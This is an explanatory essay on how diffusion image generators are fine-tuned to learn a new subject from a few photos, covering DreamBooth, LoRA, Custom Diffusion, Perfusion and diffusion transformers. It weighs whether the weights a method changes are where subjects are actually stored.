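# What personalization fine-tuning shows about where diffusion models store subjects

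## How an image generator is taught a new subject, and what "stored" can mean

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that draws a picture to fit a written prompt, starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It can draw dogs, teapots and many famous people because its training data included captioned pictures of them. It cannot draw one private person's dog, and a longer description does not help much. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) described a yellow alarm clock to Google's Imagen model, down to the yellow number three on the right of its face, and the resulting clocks still looked clearly different from the real one.

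Personalization means teaching a trained generator a new subject (one particular thing or person) from a few images, usually three to five, so that prompts can place it in new scenes. *Personalized Image Generation with Deep Generative Models* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 180 such methods for diffusion models in about two years. It sorts them by where the subject is introduced: the starting noise, the text input, the network's internal features or its parameters. Some methods change very few parameters, and several authors have taken this as a sign of where in the network subjects are stored. Whether that inference holds depends on what each part of the network does and on what "stored" means.

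### From a prompt to a picture

Most of the founding studies used version 1 of Stable Diffusion, an open model from 2022. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the latent diffusion design that it follows.

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its index in a fixed dictionary. The index selects one row from a table of vectors. This vector, called the token embedding, is the same for "dog" in every prompt. Textual Inversion, the method in *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022), learns one new token embedding without changing any of the model's weights.

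The embeddings then pass through a text encoder. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, Stable Diffusion v1 uses the text half of CLIP ViT-L/14, a network that OpenAI had already trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder's weights stayed fixed while the image network trained. The encoder outputs one vector, called a text feature, for each token. Unlike the token embedding, the text feature for "dog" can depend on other words in the prompt.

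The image side works on a compressed picture. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that shrinks an image and a decoder that restores it. The encoder turns 512 × 512 pixels in three colours into a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each point, a forty-eighth as many values. Generation starts from a grid of pure noise. A U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that narrows the grid and widens it again, takes the noisy grid and the text features and predicts the noise. The sampling program removes some of the predicted noise and runs the U-Net again on the result, typically a few dozen times. The decoder then turns the clean grid into pixels.

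Training needs only captioned images and a supply of noise. Write $z$ for the compressed training image, $\epsilon$ for the added noise, $t$ for the time step that fixes how much noise there is, $z_t$ for the noisy grid and $\tau(y)$ for the text features of the caption $y$. The U-Net, with weights $\theta$, produces a guess $\epsilon_\theta$ at the noise, and training lowers the average squared error of that guess:

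$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

This loss has no term for dogs, beaches or identity. Most personalization methods keep it, train on photographs of the new subject, and differ in which parameters they update.

The text reaches the picture through cross-attention layers, which sit at several depths of the U-Net. Let $\varphi(z_t)$ be the image features entering such a layer, one vector for each position in the grid. The layer has three weight matrices, for queries, keys and values:

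$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \qquad K = W_K\,\tau(y), \qquad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores every image position against every token. The softmax turns each position's scores into proportions that add up to one, and the position receives the tokens' value vectors mixed in those proportions. If positions in the middle of the grid match the key for "dog", they receive mostly the value vector for "dog". A word's key therefore determines where in the image the word has an effect, and its value determines what that effect is. $W_K$ and $W_V$ are also the only U-Net weights that multiply the text features directly. For this reason, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, chose to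 train only those two matrices in the U-Net.

### Diffusion transformers have no such junction

Newer generators have largely replaced the U-Net with a transformer, which treats the picture as a sequence of patches, or image tokens. The first diffusion transformers for text-to-image work mainly kept cross-attention, as *TIDE* (2026) notes. The break came with Stable Diffusion 3. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, argued against feeding the image network a fixed text representation and joined the two sequences instead:

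$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[Q_{\text{txt}};Q_{\text{img}}]\,[K_{\text{txt}};K_{\text{img}}]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V_{\text{txt}};V_{\text{img}}]$$

The semicolons mean that one sequence follows the other. Every token, text or image, now attends to every other token in a single operation. Text and image keep separate weight matrices, but information flows both ways, so each layer updates the text vectors using the partly formed image. In Stable Diffusion v1, the text vectors are the same at every layer and every step.

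FLUX.1, an open model from Black Forest Labs, begins with 19 "double-stream" blocks of the kind just described (*ReFlex*, 2025). According to *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), the two sequences then merge and pass through 38 "single-stream" blocks, in which text and image tokens share the same weights. No key or value matrix in these blocks handles text alone. The training target also differs. Given a mixture $(1-t)x + t\epsilon$ of the clean image $x$ and noise $\epsilon$, the network predicts the difference $\epsilon - x$.

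FLUX.2 has the same two types of block, and Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, point out that it has no single layer where text and image meet. A finding about the cross-attention weights of Stable Diffusion v1 therefore has no direct counterpart in these models. Researchers have to decide which of their weights to compare before they can ask whether a similar finding holds.

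### DreamBooth

Suppose the subject is a corgi with a torn left ear, and its owner has four photographs of it. DreamBooth, a method from Ruiz and colleagues, gives every photograph the same caption, "a [identifier] dog", and continues the model's ordinary training on these four image-caption pairs. The identifier is often "sks". After about a thousand steps, which took about five minutes on one data-centre GPU, the prompt "a sks dog on the moon" should produce this corgi on the moon.

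The identifier has to be a token that means almost nothing to the model. An English word such as "unique" already has a meaning, which training must first undo. A random string has a similar problem, because the tokenizer may split it into single letters, and the model has already learned a lot about those. Ruiz and colleagues therefore looked up rare tokens in the vocabulary and used short sequences of them.

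The class noun in the caption, such as "dog", greatly affects how closely the generated images resemble the subject. On five subjects, training with the correct noun gave a likeness score of 0.744 (DINO, explained below), compared with 0.454 for a randomly chosen wrong noun and 0.303 for no noun. One backpack captioned as a "can" during training sometimes came out cylindrical. So a large part of what the tuned model draws comes from what it already associated with the word "dog", and the rest comes from the photographs.

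DreamBooth trains all layers of the image network because Ruiz and colleagues got the closest likeness that way. Versions of DreamBooth differ in how they treat the text encoder, and the one Kumari and colleagues used for comparison left it frozen. Training so many weights on so few pictures can cause two failures.

One problem is overfitting, in which the model learns the photographs along with the subject. *DreamBlend* (Ram, Neiman and colleagues, 2024) tracked this while a model was trained on a backpack with DreamBooth, using the prompt "a sks backpack on a cobblestone street" throughout. At step 5, the model generated the right street but the wrong backpack. By step 250, it had learned the backpack, and the attention for "sks" was concentrated on the logo, but the attention for "cobble", "stone" and "street" was starting to shift towards the backpack too. At step 1,000, every word attended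 mostly to the backpack, and the model returned one of the input photographs whatever noise it started from.

The other is language drift. The captions repeatedly pair "dog" with a single corgi, so the model gradually loses the ability to generate other dogs, and the prompt "a dog" begins to return the corgi. Kumari and colleagues saw the same thing with a moongate, a circular garden gate. After they trained a model without a safeguard, the prompt "photo of a moon" produced pictures that looked like moongates.

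Prior preservation is DreamBooth's safeguard against both failures. Before training starts, the untouched model generates about a thousand pictures for the prompt "a dog". These join the training set with that plain caption, and the loss gains a second term:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w_t\lVert \hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon,\, c) - x \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\, w_{t'}\lVert \hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_{t'} x_{pr} + \sigma_{t'} \epsilon',\, c_{pr}) - x_{pr} \rVert_2^2\right]$$

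In the left-hand term, $x$ is a photograph of the corgi and $c$ encodes "a sks dog". In the right-hand term, $x_{pr}$ is one of the generated dogs and $c_{pr}$ encodes "a dog". The factors $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ set the mixture of image and noise, $w$ weights the time steps, and $\lambda$, which Ruiz and colleagues set to 1, fixes how much the old dogs count. (DreamBooth's formula has the network predict the clean image $\hat{x}$ where Stable Diffusion's loss has it predict the noise. Either can be computed from the other.)

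On 15 subjects with Imagen, the extra term cut the resemblance between ordinary members of the class and the specific subject from 0.664 to 0.493 and slightly raised the diversity of the pictures, but it also lowered the likeness score from 0.712 to 0.684. The model trained without the term scored better on likeness even though it drifted more and produced less varied pictures, which is a reason to look closely at how people measure likeness.

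### LoRA

A full DreamBooth run produces a changed copy of every weight matrix in the image network. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the form of the change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models, and people who personalize image generators soon took it over. Where $W_0$ is an original matrix of size $d \times k$ and $\Delta W$ is the weight update, meaning fine-tuned weights minus original weights,

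$$W = W_0 + \Delta W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},\quad r \ll \min(d,k)$$

Training changes only the two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, while $W_0$ stays frozen. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a rank $r$ of 4, this means training 8,000 numbers instead of the million trained in full fine-tuning. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first. In practice, the product $BA$ is also scaled by a constant factor $\alpha/r$. The formula limits how complicated the change to a matrix can be, but the person running the training chooses which matrices to change.

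### Scores for likeness, and how copying inflates them

Two sorts of score recur throughout the literature. Image alignment measures how closely the generated pictures resemble the subject's photographs. An image network $f$ turns each picture into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of $n$ photographs $x_i$ and $m$ generated images $\hat{x}_j$:

$$S_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(f(x_i),\, f(\hat{x}_j)\big)$$

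The score is called CLIP-I when $f$ is CLIP's image encoder, and DINO when $f$ is DINO, a network that learned from images without labels or captions. CLIP-T measures text alignment as the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of each generated image and its prompt. *Diffu-LoRA* (2026) still evaluates with these three scores, four years after DreamBooth.

CLIP learned from captions, so it has trouble telling apart two things that fit the same caption, such as two different yellow clocks. Ruiz and colleagues preferred DINO for that reason. On their 30 subjects, real photographs of the same subject averaged 0.774 on DINO and 0.885 on CLIP-I. DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion reached 0.668 and 0.803, and Textual Inversion reached 0.569 and 0.780. People comparing pairs of pictures judged DreamBooth's the better likeness 68 per cent of the time and Textual Inversion's 22 per cent, so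 viewers can see a gap of 0.1 on DINO.

Neither image score distinguishes a faithful new picture from a copy of a training photograph. If four photographs of the corgi have an average similarity to one another of 0.774, a model that ignores the prompt and returns one of them scores 1 against that photograph and about 0.774 against each of the others, for an average of 0.83. No method in the comparison above that generates new pictures comes near that. Gal and colleagues included in their evaluation a hypothetical model that only returns its training images. Their own method scored similarly, but they warned against taking that score at face value because CLIP is not very sensitive to shape.

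Partial copying also raises CLIP-I and DINO scores. According to *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026), matching backgrounds, lighting, colours, viewpoints and poses all increase them, even if the model has learned nothing about the subject that would carry over to a new scene. Measuring text alignment helps detect some copying, because a reprinted photograph of a dog on a sofa fits "a sks dog on the moon" badly, but it helps little when the prompt describes something close to the original setting.

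When the subject is a person, researchers usually measure likeness by comparing vectors from a face-recognition network. A copied pose or gaze direction affects these vectors too, as *Meta-LoRA* (2025) found. It therefore compares each generated face with photographs of the same person other than the one used for training. *AnyPhoto* (2026) likewise uses similarity to a separate real photograph as its main measure, and adds a score for how strongly the result is biased towards the input picture. Many of the founding studies had no such check, so it is safest to read their likeness scores alongside the text alignment of the same run.

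### Four claims about one dog

Suppose a model can now draw the corgi with the torn ear on request, and someone says the dog is stored in a particular group of weights. That claim could mean any of four things.

"Stored" could mean that *these weights changed most*. Researchers can test this by training every weight on the photographs and comparing each layer before and after. Kumari and colleagues ranked the layers by relative change, $\lVert\theta'_l - \theta_l\rVert / \lVert\theta_l\rVert$, where $\theta_l$ and $\theta'_l$ are the weights of layer $l$ before and after training.

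"Stored" could also mean that *training these weights is enough*. To test this, one freezes all the other weights, trains only this group, and checks whether the torn ear appears in the pictures. "Enough" needs a standard, such as the likeness that full training achieves, and more than one group of weights may meet it.

A stronger reading is that *these weights hold what is specific to the dog*. The model could already draw the short legs and long back that the dog shares with other corgis before it was fine-tuned. The torn ear and the exact markings are specific to this dog. One could test the claim by fine-tuning one copy of the model on this corgi and another on a neighbour's corgi, then swapping only the chosen weights between the copies. If the claim is true, the copy trained on the neighbour's corgi should now draw the torn ear.

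The last possible meaning of "stored" is that *the model loses the ability without those weights*. To test this, one sets the weights to zero, or returns them to their values before fine-tuning, and then tries to get the corgi with any prompt that might work. The loss has to be selective, because a model that can no longer draw any dog has lost much more than the ability to draw this corgi.

The site of change is the set of parameters that a method altered to teach the model a subject. A storage site must hold the information needed to draw the subject, and removing it must take away the model's ability to do so. The same weights could be both, but establishing each requires a separate experiment.

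Some generators can also draw the corgi without storing any of it in their weights. FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 accept a photograph alongside the prompt and need no fine-tuning. Once the photograph is removed, they can draw the subject no better than before. Ge and colleagues traced what happens to such a photograph inside FLUX.2. Colour and style reached the output through the text tokens, while a person's exact identity passed directly from the photograph's tokens to those of the new image.

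A subject can enter a model's weights through fine-tuning or through pretraining. The newly taught corgi was added by fine-tuning, so there is an original model that cannot draw it, and the weight update $\Delta W$ is the entire difference between the two models. Subtracting all of $\Delta W$ is bound to remove the dog, so a removal test on a taught subject is informative only when it removes part of the update. The model learned the Eiffel Tower during pretraining, from many captioned pictures mixed in with everything else, under a name that people already used for it. No one has a copy of the model from just before it learned the tower, and no $\Delta W$ belongs to the tower alone.

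## Training only the key and value weights of cross-attention

Custom Diffusion, a method that Kumari and colleagues published in 2022, teaches Stable Diffusion a new subject by training the key and value matrices in each cross-attention layer and the embedding of one new word. To develop the method, they first trained the whole U-Net and compared how much its layers changed, which tests whether certain weights change most. They then trained only the key and value weights and compared the resulting pictures, which tests whether training those weights is enough.

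### How far each layer moved

Kumari and colleagues measured each layer's relative change by dividing the norm of the update by the norm of the original weights. They averaged this ratio within three groups: cross-attention, self-attention (where information passes between image positions instead of coming from the text), and everything else, mainly convolutions and normalization layers. Cross-attention had by far the highest average, although it makes up only 5 per cent of the model's parameters. Their published plot comes from a model trained on 135 pictures of moongates, a category rather than a particular gate. They reported similar plots for their other datasets, which include pets and toys with four to twelve photographs each.

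A ratio of norms can be high because the weights moved a long way or because they were small to begin with. Take two layers with $n$ weights each. A typical weight in layer A is 0.01 and a typical weight in layer B is 0.05, and fine-tuning moves every weight in both layers by 0.001. Then

$$\Delta_A = \frac{0.001\sqrt{n}}{0.01\sqrt{n}} = 10\%, \qquad \Delta_B = \frac{0.001\sqrt{n}}{0.05\sqrt{n}} = 2\%$$

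Layer A appears to have changed five times as much as layer B, although training did the same thing to both. The number of weights cancels out, so the ratio would be the same even if one layer were much larger.

Some optimizers do move weights by roughly equal amounts. Adam, a common choice for diffusion models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. Weights with tiny and large gradients then move by similar amounts, about one learning rate per step, as long as their gradients keep the same sign. Under plain gradient descent, a weight moves in proportion to its gradient, so a large movement at least means the loss was sensitive to that weight. Kumari and colleagues do not name their optimizer or give the absolute changes and original norms alongside the ratios, so it is unclear how much of cross-attention's higher ratio comes from the size of its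 starting weights.

The ratio also does not measure each group's share of the whole update. If every cross-attention weight moved twice as far as every other weight, cross-attention, with 5 per cent of the parameters, would account for $0.05 \times 4 / (0.05 \times 4 + 0.95)$ of the update's squared norm, or about 17 per cent. The other 83 per cent would be in layers that the plot shows as barely changing.

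Cross-attention also stands out in *Not All Layers Are Created Equal* (2026), which lets training choose a separate LoRA rank for each layer of SDXL, a later U-Net model. The maximum rank occurred more often in cross-attention than in self-attention. But neither this result nor the 2022 plot singles out the key and value matrices. A cross-attention layer also has query and output matrices, and the plot averages over the whole layer. Custom Diffusion's reason for training only keys and values came from the architecture, not from these measurements.

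### Training two matrices per layer

Custom Diffusion trains on captions such as "photo of a V* dog", where V* is the new word. The embedding of V* starts as a copy of a rare token's embedding and is trained together with $W_K$ and $W_V$ in every cross-attention layer. The text encoder and the rest of the U-Net stay frozen. To limit language drift, Kumari and colleagues mix in 200 real photographs whose captions resemble the subject's, whereas DreamBooth uses pictures that the model generated. They also resize the subject's photographs at random and add "far away" or "close up" to the caption to match. Training takes about six minutes on two data-centre GPUs and produces 75 megabytes of new weights, compared with 3 gigabytes for DreamBooth.

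They compared the method with DreamBooth, Textual Inversion, and a version of the method that trains the whole U-Net. The scores below are averages over their test subjects. KID, or kernel inception distance, compares generated pictures with real ones that have the same captions. Lower is better, and a high value suggests the model has overfitted or has become worse at generating ordinary members of the category.

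| Method | What it trains | Learning rate | Steps | Image alignment | Text alignment | KID (× 10³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom Diffusion | Keys, values, new word | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 250 | 0.775 | 0.795 | 20.96 |
| Same recipe, full training | Whole U-Net, new word | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 500 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 19.27 |
| DreamBooth | Whole U-Net | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,500 | 0.776 | 0.781 | 32.53 |
| Textual Inversion | New word | 4 × 10⁻² | 5,000 | 0.827 | 0.670 | 22.27 |

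Custom Diffusion matches DreamBooth on likeness and follows prompts slightly better. It also beats full training on likeness for nine of the ten subjects. The exception is a tortoise plushy, for which Custom Diffusion scores 0.784 and full training scores 0.822. Textual Inversion has the highest likeness score and by far the lowest text alignment, which is the pattern that copying produces.

Human raters also slightly preferred Custom Diffusion. They judged its pictures closer to the subject 56.6 per cent of the time against DreamBooth and 54.0 per cent against full training. They judged its pictures a better fit to the prompt 53.5 per cent of the time against DreamBooth and 55.2 per cent against full training. Each figure has a margin of about 2.5 points. Kumari and colleagues later repeated the comparison with DreamBooth on 101 subjects, using generated pictures as the safeguard for both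 methods. DreamBooth scored slightly higher on likeness (0.752 against 0.744) and slightly lower on text alignment (0.752 against 0.760).

Training only the keys, the values and the embedding of one word is enough to match DreamBooth on CLIP similarity. But CLIP is weak on fine detail, so a model could match DreamBooth on this score and still get a detail wrong, such as a subject's torn ear.

The new word's embedding is small, but training it improves the likeness to the subject. When Kumari and colleagues froze the embedding and trained only the key and value matrices, average image alignment fell from 0.774 to 0.733, while text alignment rose from 0.795 to 0.816. Image alignment fell from 0.848 to 0.757 for a cat and from 0.768 to 0.688 for a table. The average drop of 0.041 is larger than the gap between Custom Diffusion and full training. Custom Diffusion therefore changes the embedding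 as well as the key and value matrices, and an account that mentions only cross-attention leaves out part of what the method learned.

### Why full training scored lower

Full training gave lower image alignment than training only the key and value weights, the same text alignment and a slightly better KID. On these scores, it looks more like the fully trained model learned too little about the subject than that it overfitted. Having far more trainable weights does make it easier for a model to memorize four photographs, but an overfitted model typically has high image alignment and low text alignment.

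The training settings may be part of the reason. Full training used a tenth of Custom Diffusion's learning rate for twice as many steps. The learning rate times the number of steps is therefore 0.004, compared with 0.02 for Custom Diffusion, and under an optimizer like Adam this product roughly limits how far a weight can move. Kumari and colleagues lowered the rate because full training worked better that way. Overfitting may still contribute indirectly, if it is why the larger set of weights needed a lower rate. Because the comparison changes both the weights and the settings, the difference of 0.027 cannot be attributed to the choice of weights alone.

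Custom Diffusion's tie with DreamBooth on likeness also depends partly on how the photographs were prepared. Without random resizing, its likeness score falls to 0.736, well below DreamBooth's 0.776, and the description of the DreamBooth baseline mentions no such resizing. Custom Diffusion's lead on KID comes mostly from the extra real pictures used in training as a safeguard. When generated pictures replace them, its KID rises from 20.96 to 34.70, which is worse than DreamBooth's.

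Other groups' results also suggest that training these matrices can lead to underfitting or overfitting, depending on the subjects, the number of steps and the measure of likeness. *SVDiff* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that Custom Diffusion tended to underfit, and that its pictures followed the prompt but did not look enough like the subject. *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* (Tewel, Gal and colleagues, 2023) reports that the official code, run with its recommended settings, favoured likeness even when that meant overfitting, and that stopping at 200 steps gave a better balance.

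### A route for text, and perhaps not a store

Text enters the U-Net only through $W_K$ and $W_V$, so these matrices are a natural place to attach a new subject to a word, whether or not the model stores subjects there. When everything else in the U-Net is frozen, the trained matrices turn the text feature for "V*" into new keys and values. The convolutions, self-attention layers and query matrices that turn those vectors into fur, ears and shadows do not change. If the corgi appears with its torn ear, the frozen layers must already have been able to draw such an ear when given suitable inputs.

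The trained matrices could be described as containing the dog or as containing an instruction that makes the other layers draw it, and a successful run of Custom Diffusion fits both descriptions. The swap test with the neighbour's corgi would not settle which is right. Exchanging the matrices and the new word between two Custom Diffusion models would exchange the dogs in either case, because the models are otherwise identical. The trained weights hold what is specific to the dog because the method allows nothing else to change, so we can't infer where a DreamBooth run on the same four photographs would have stored the torn ear, or where pretraining stored the Eiffel Tower.

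Later work has kept this engineering choice. C-LoRA, a method for learning subjects one after another, attaches its low-rank updates to the same key and value matrices (Jha, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Mining Your Own Secrets*). Limiting updates to these matrices also made it possible to merge separately trained subjects with a closed-form formula.

### Twelve other choices of weights

If keys and values were the best place to train a subject, adding other weights should not help much. Han and colleagues tested this by training 12 subsets of Stable Diffusion's U-Net on five subjects. A weight matrix can be broken down into a set of directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The researchers trained only a spectral shift, which changes the strengths and keeps the directions fixed.

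Three of the subsets were the whole U-Net, all the cross-attention weights, and only the cross-attention key and value weights. Three more grouped the weights by shape: one-dimensional weights such as biases, two-dimensional matrices (which include all the attention projections), and four-dimensional convolution kernels. The other six covered the downward, middle and upward parts of the U-Net, with one subset for all the weights in each part and another for only its cross-attention weights.

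Training all of cross-attention generally kept the subject's identity better than training only the keys and values, and training all two-dimensional matrices did better still. None of the three parts of the U-Net was sufficient by itself, although the upward part, which enlarges the grid again towards the final picture, came closest.

Larger subsets have more trainable parameters, which explains some of the ranking. The spectral shifts for keys and values take up 85 kilobytes, those for all of cross-attention 194, and those for all two-dimensional matrices 617. Which matrices are trained evidently matters too, because the shifts for the upward part take up 789 kilobytes and still failed to preserve identity.

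Training only singular values also restricts keys and values more than Custom Diffusion does. A spectral shift can strengthen or weaken directions that $W_V$ already has, but it cannot add new ones. Ordinary training can, so keys and values might do better under it than they did here. Han and colleagues also show the alignment scores for the subsets only as points on a plot, and five subjects are too few to rank similar subsets with confidence. Still, their ranking suggests that training other parts of the network also helps, since the query and output matrices of cross-attention made a visible difference, and so did two-dimensional matrices outside cross-attention.

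Those other matrices include the self-attention weights, which several researchers associate with appearance. Malca, Samuel and Chechik (2025), in *Per-Query Visual Concept Learning*, build on earlier work that found object appearance largely encoded in particular self-attention layers. They give a model already trained on the subject one more training step for a specific prompt. This step compares the generated picture with a reference photograph, using self-attention features to judge identity and cross-attention maps to judge how the prompt's words are placed. Adding this step improved six personalization methods in tests on Stable Diffusion, SDXL and FLUX.

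This result concerns activations, the values a layer computes while generating a particular image. A subject's appearance can be easy to read from self-attention activations even if the information came from elsewhere, such as the value vectors of cross-attention a few layers earlier. Still, the result suggests that looking only at the text-side weights to judge where a subject is stored misses much of the processing that makes it recognizable.

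### Keys for place, values for appearance

Custom Diffusion trains keys and values together. Tewel and colleagues separated them because they play different roles in attention, and called the keys the "where" pathway and the values the "what" pathway. If this division holds, a new dog should need new values but could use the same keys as dogs in general.

In a model trained with Textual Inversion, the attention for the new word "dog*" spread over the entire picture, so other words in the prompt had little effect. "Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization" attributes this common failure to the keys, which can overfit to the layout of a handful of photographs. Its method, Perfusion, uses key-locking, which makes the new word produce the keys of its category, and trains only the word's values and embedding.

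Simply replacing the key and value vectors at the new word's position would not work well, because the text encoder mixes information between words. By the time the prompt reaches the U-Net, the features for "wearing" or "hat" may carry traces of the teddy bear that the prompt mentions. Perfusion instead edits the matrices, adapting a technique that other researchers had devised for changing facts in language models. Let $i_*$ be the typical text feature of the new word, which Perfusion estimates as a running average during training, and let $o_*$ be the output that the layer should give for it. The basic edit to a matrix $W$ is

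$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(o_* - W i_*)\,(C^{-1} i_*)^{\top}}{i_*^{\top} C^{-1} i_*}$$

Here $C$ describes how text features usually vary together and is estimated from 100,000 image captions. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $i_*$ gives exactly $o_*$. A text feature $e$ that is unrelated to $i_*$, meaning $i_*^{\top} C^{-1} e = 0$, gives the same output as before. The edit is rank-one because the added term is one column times one row.

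For the key matrices, $o_*$ is fixed in advance as the key of the category word, for example the key for "teddy" in "a photo of a teddy". For the value matrices, training learns $o_*$ from the subject's photographs, with one output vector for each matrix. The whole addition takes up about 100 kilobytes.

In practice, text features of related words overlap, and edits for several subjects would interfere. Tewel and colleagues therefore add a gate. Let $g$ measure how much of $i_*$ a text feature $e$ contains, with $g = 1$ for $i_*$ itself and $g = 0$ for an unrelated feature. The layer's output becomes

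$$h = W(e - g\,i_*) + o_*\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{g - \beta}{\tau}\right), \qquad g = \frac{i_*^{\top} C^{-1} e}{i_*^{\top} C^{-1} i_*}$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. With the training settings $\beta = 0.75$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the new word itself receives 92 per cent of $o_*$. A feature with half the overlap receives about 8 per cent, and an unrelated one less than a tenth of a per cent. Changing $\beta$ after training makes the subject stronger or weaker in the picture.

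In tests on 11 subjects with Stable Diffusion 1.5, key-locking improved text alignment without much loss of likeness. When Tewel and colleagues trained the keys as well, the pictures came closer to the poses and appearance in the training photographs but matched the prompt less well. With locked keys, the model could draw a cat sitting up and reading a book like a person. Human raters ranked Perfusion first on average, Custom Diffusion second and DreamBooth third.

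This further narrows the set of weights sufficient to store a subject. The key matrices, half of those that Custom Diffusion trains, can keep the behaviour they have for the subject's category. Much of what the trained keys had learned appears to have been about the photographs rather than the dog.

Two of Perfusion's other results make the division between "where" and "what" less clear. When Tewel and colleagues locked a particular pot to the keys of "shoe", the model drew a shoe-shaped object in the style of the pot. When they locked a cat to the keys of "lamp", the cat lit up. The shoe result fits their account if "where" includes an object's outline, since an outline depends on which positions belong to the object. But shape also helps make a subject recognizable. A corgi's torn ear, for example, is part of both its outline and its appearance, so the keys may help draw it.

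With the keys locked, the values picked up properties of the category. As training continued, a cat toy locked to "toy" became more toy-like in new scenes and less like the actual object. Tewel and colleagues had expected an effect like this. The values that a layer adds to the picture shape the queries at the next denoising step, and those queries must match the locked keys for the word to keep its place in the picture. Training therefore pushes the values towards features that the key for "toy" will match. Although keys and values have separate weight matrices, training one affects which weights work in the other.

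### Does the finding carry over to diffusion transformers?

The evidence so far comes mainly from U-Nets, where text enters only through cross-attention. Some diffusion transformers kept that arrangement, including PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks that read the text this way. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) used PixArt-α in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* to test whether a subject is easier to learn in some blocks than in others.

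They first looked for the blocks through which a known name affects the picture. For each block, they measured how much the tokens of a name such as "the Batman" add to the image tokens. This contribution is each image token's attention to the name, multiplied by the name's value vector and the output matrix. They averaged its size over positions, prompts and random seeds, and picked the blocks where it was largest. To check the choice, they gave those blocks a neutral prompt, with "a character" in place of "the Batman", while the other blocks kept the original. If Batman disappeared from the picture, those blocks were the ones that mattered for his name.

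The important blocks formed a narrow group in SANA, another diffusion transformer, but were more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, replacing the prompt in the top blocks removed fictional characters, landmarks and celebrities much faster than it removed animals. The chosen blocks were not the only important ones. For artistic styles in PixArt-α, the six blocks with the highest contributions lowered a style-similarity score by 0.070, slightly less than the 0.081 from the best run of six neighbouring blocks. The test also changes the prompt a block receives but not the block's weights, so it shows where the name takes effect, which may not be where the model stores information about how Batman looks.

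For a new subject, Zarei and colleagues located the blocks for its category, such as "dog", and ran DreamBooth on only nine of PixArt-α's 28 blocks. Compared with training all the blocks, this improved prompt alignment, general image quality and what they call an identity score. Despite its name, the identity score uses CLIP similarity to check whether neighbouring kinds, such as huskies and golden retrievers, still look right after the model has learned one particular dog. The result therefore shows that training fewer blocks does less damage to the rest of what the model can generate. None of the three measures compares the pictures with the dog's own photographs, so the result does not establish that the nine blocks capture the new dog better.

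In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, text reaches the image network through modulation as well as through keys and values. In modulation, a small network uses a summary vector of the prompt to set scaling and shifting factors for the tokens in every block. *TokenVerse* (2025) personalizes a model this way, learning an offset to the modulation vector for each word from one image and its caption. The original argument for training only the key and value weights was that text reaches the image network through nothing else. That argument fails for these models, regardless of which weights change most.

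Evidence from FLUX favors leaving the text-side weights untrained. In *CopyCat*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained a FLUX-based model that draws a subject from a reference photograph. The usual design adds LoRA updates to the single-stream blocks and to both the text and image weights of the double-stream blocks. Leaving out the updates to the text weights raised the DINO score from 0.656 to 0.703 and CLIP-I from 0.791 to 0.816. On a separate benchmark, the score for human identity rose from 29.1 to 38.7.

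Unlike this method, Custom Diffusion trains only weights that process text, but it also teaches the model something different. It has to connect one dog to one word, and the word can affect the picture only through the text-side weights. The model that Zheng and colleagues trained learns a general skill, copying whatever subject a photograph shows, and it receives the subject as image tokens, so it makes sense that image weights are the better place for that skill. Both versions also train the single-stream weights, which process text tokens too, so the experiment does not exclude text processing entirely. It also does not test whether FLUX would learn a new word for one particular dog better in its image weights.

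Two other measurements suggest that depth matters in this family of models. *SplitFlux* (2025) gave some of FLUX.1's 57 blocks a second prompt and checked whether its content or style appeared in the picture. A second prompt in blocks 1 to 19, the double-stream blocks, had no effect on either. In blocks 20 to 29, the first ten single-stream blocks, it always changed the content and never changed the style. In blocks 30 to 57, it changed the style 95 per cent of the time and never changed the content.

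*CRAFT* (2026) examined FLUX.2-klein, a later model, as it generated pictures of subjects from reference photographs. Across 100 pairs of photographs and prompts, the paper compared each block's attention to the photographed subject with the subject's outline in the new picture. In single-stream blocks 1, 8 and 9, attention matched the outline clearly better than in the rest of the network.

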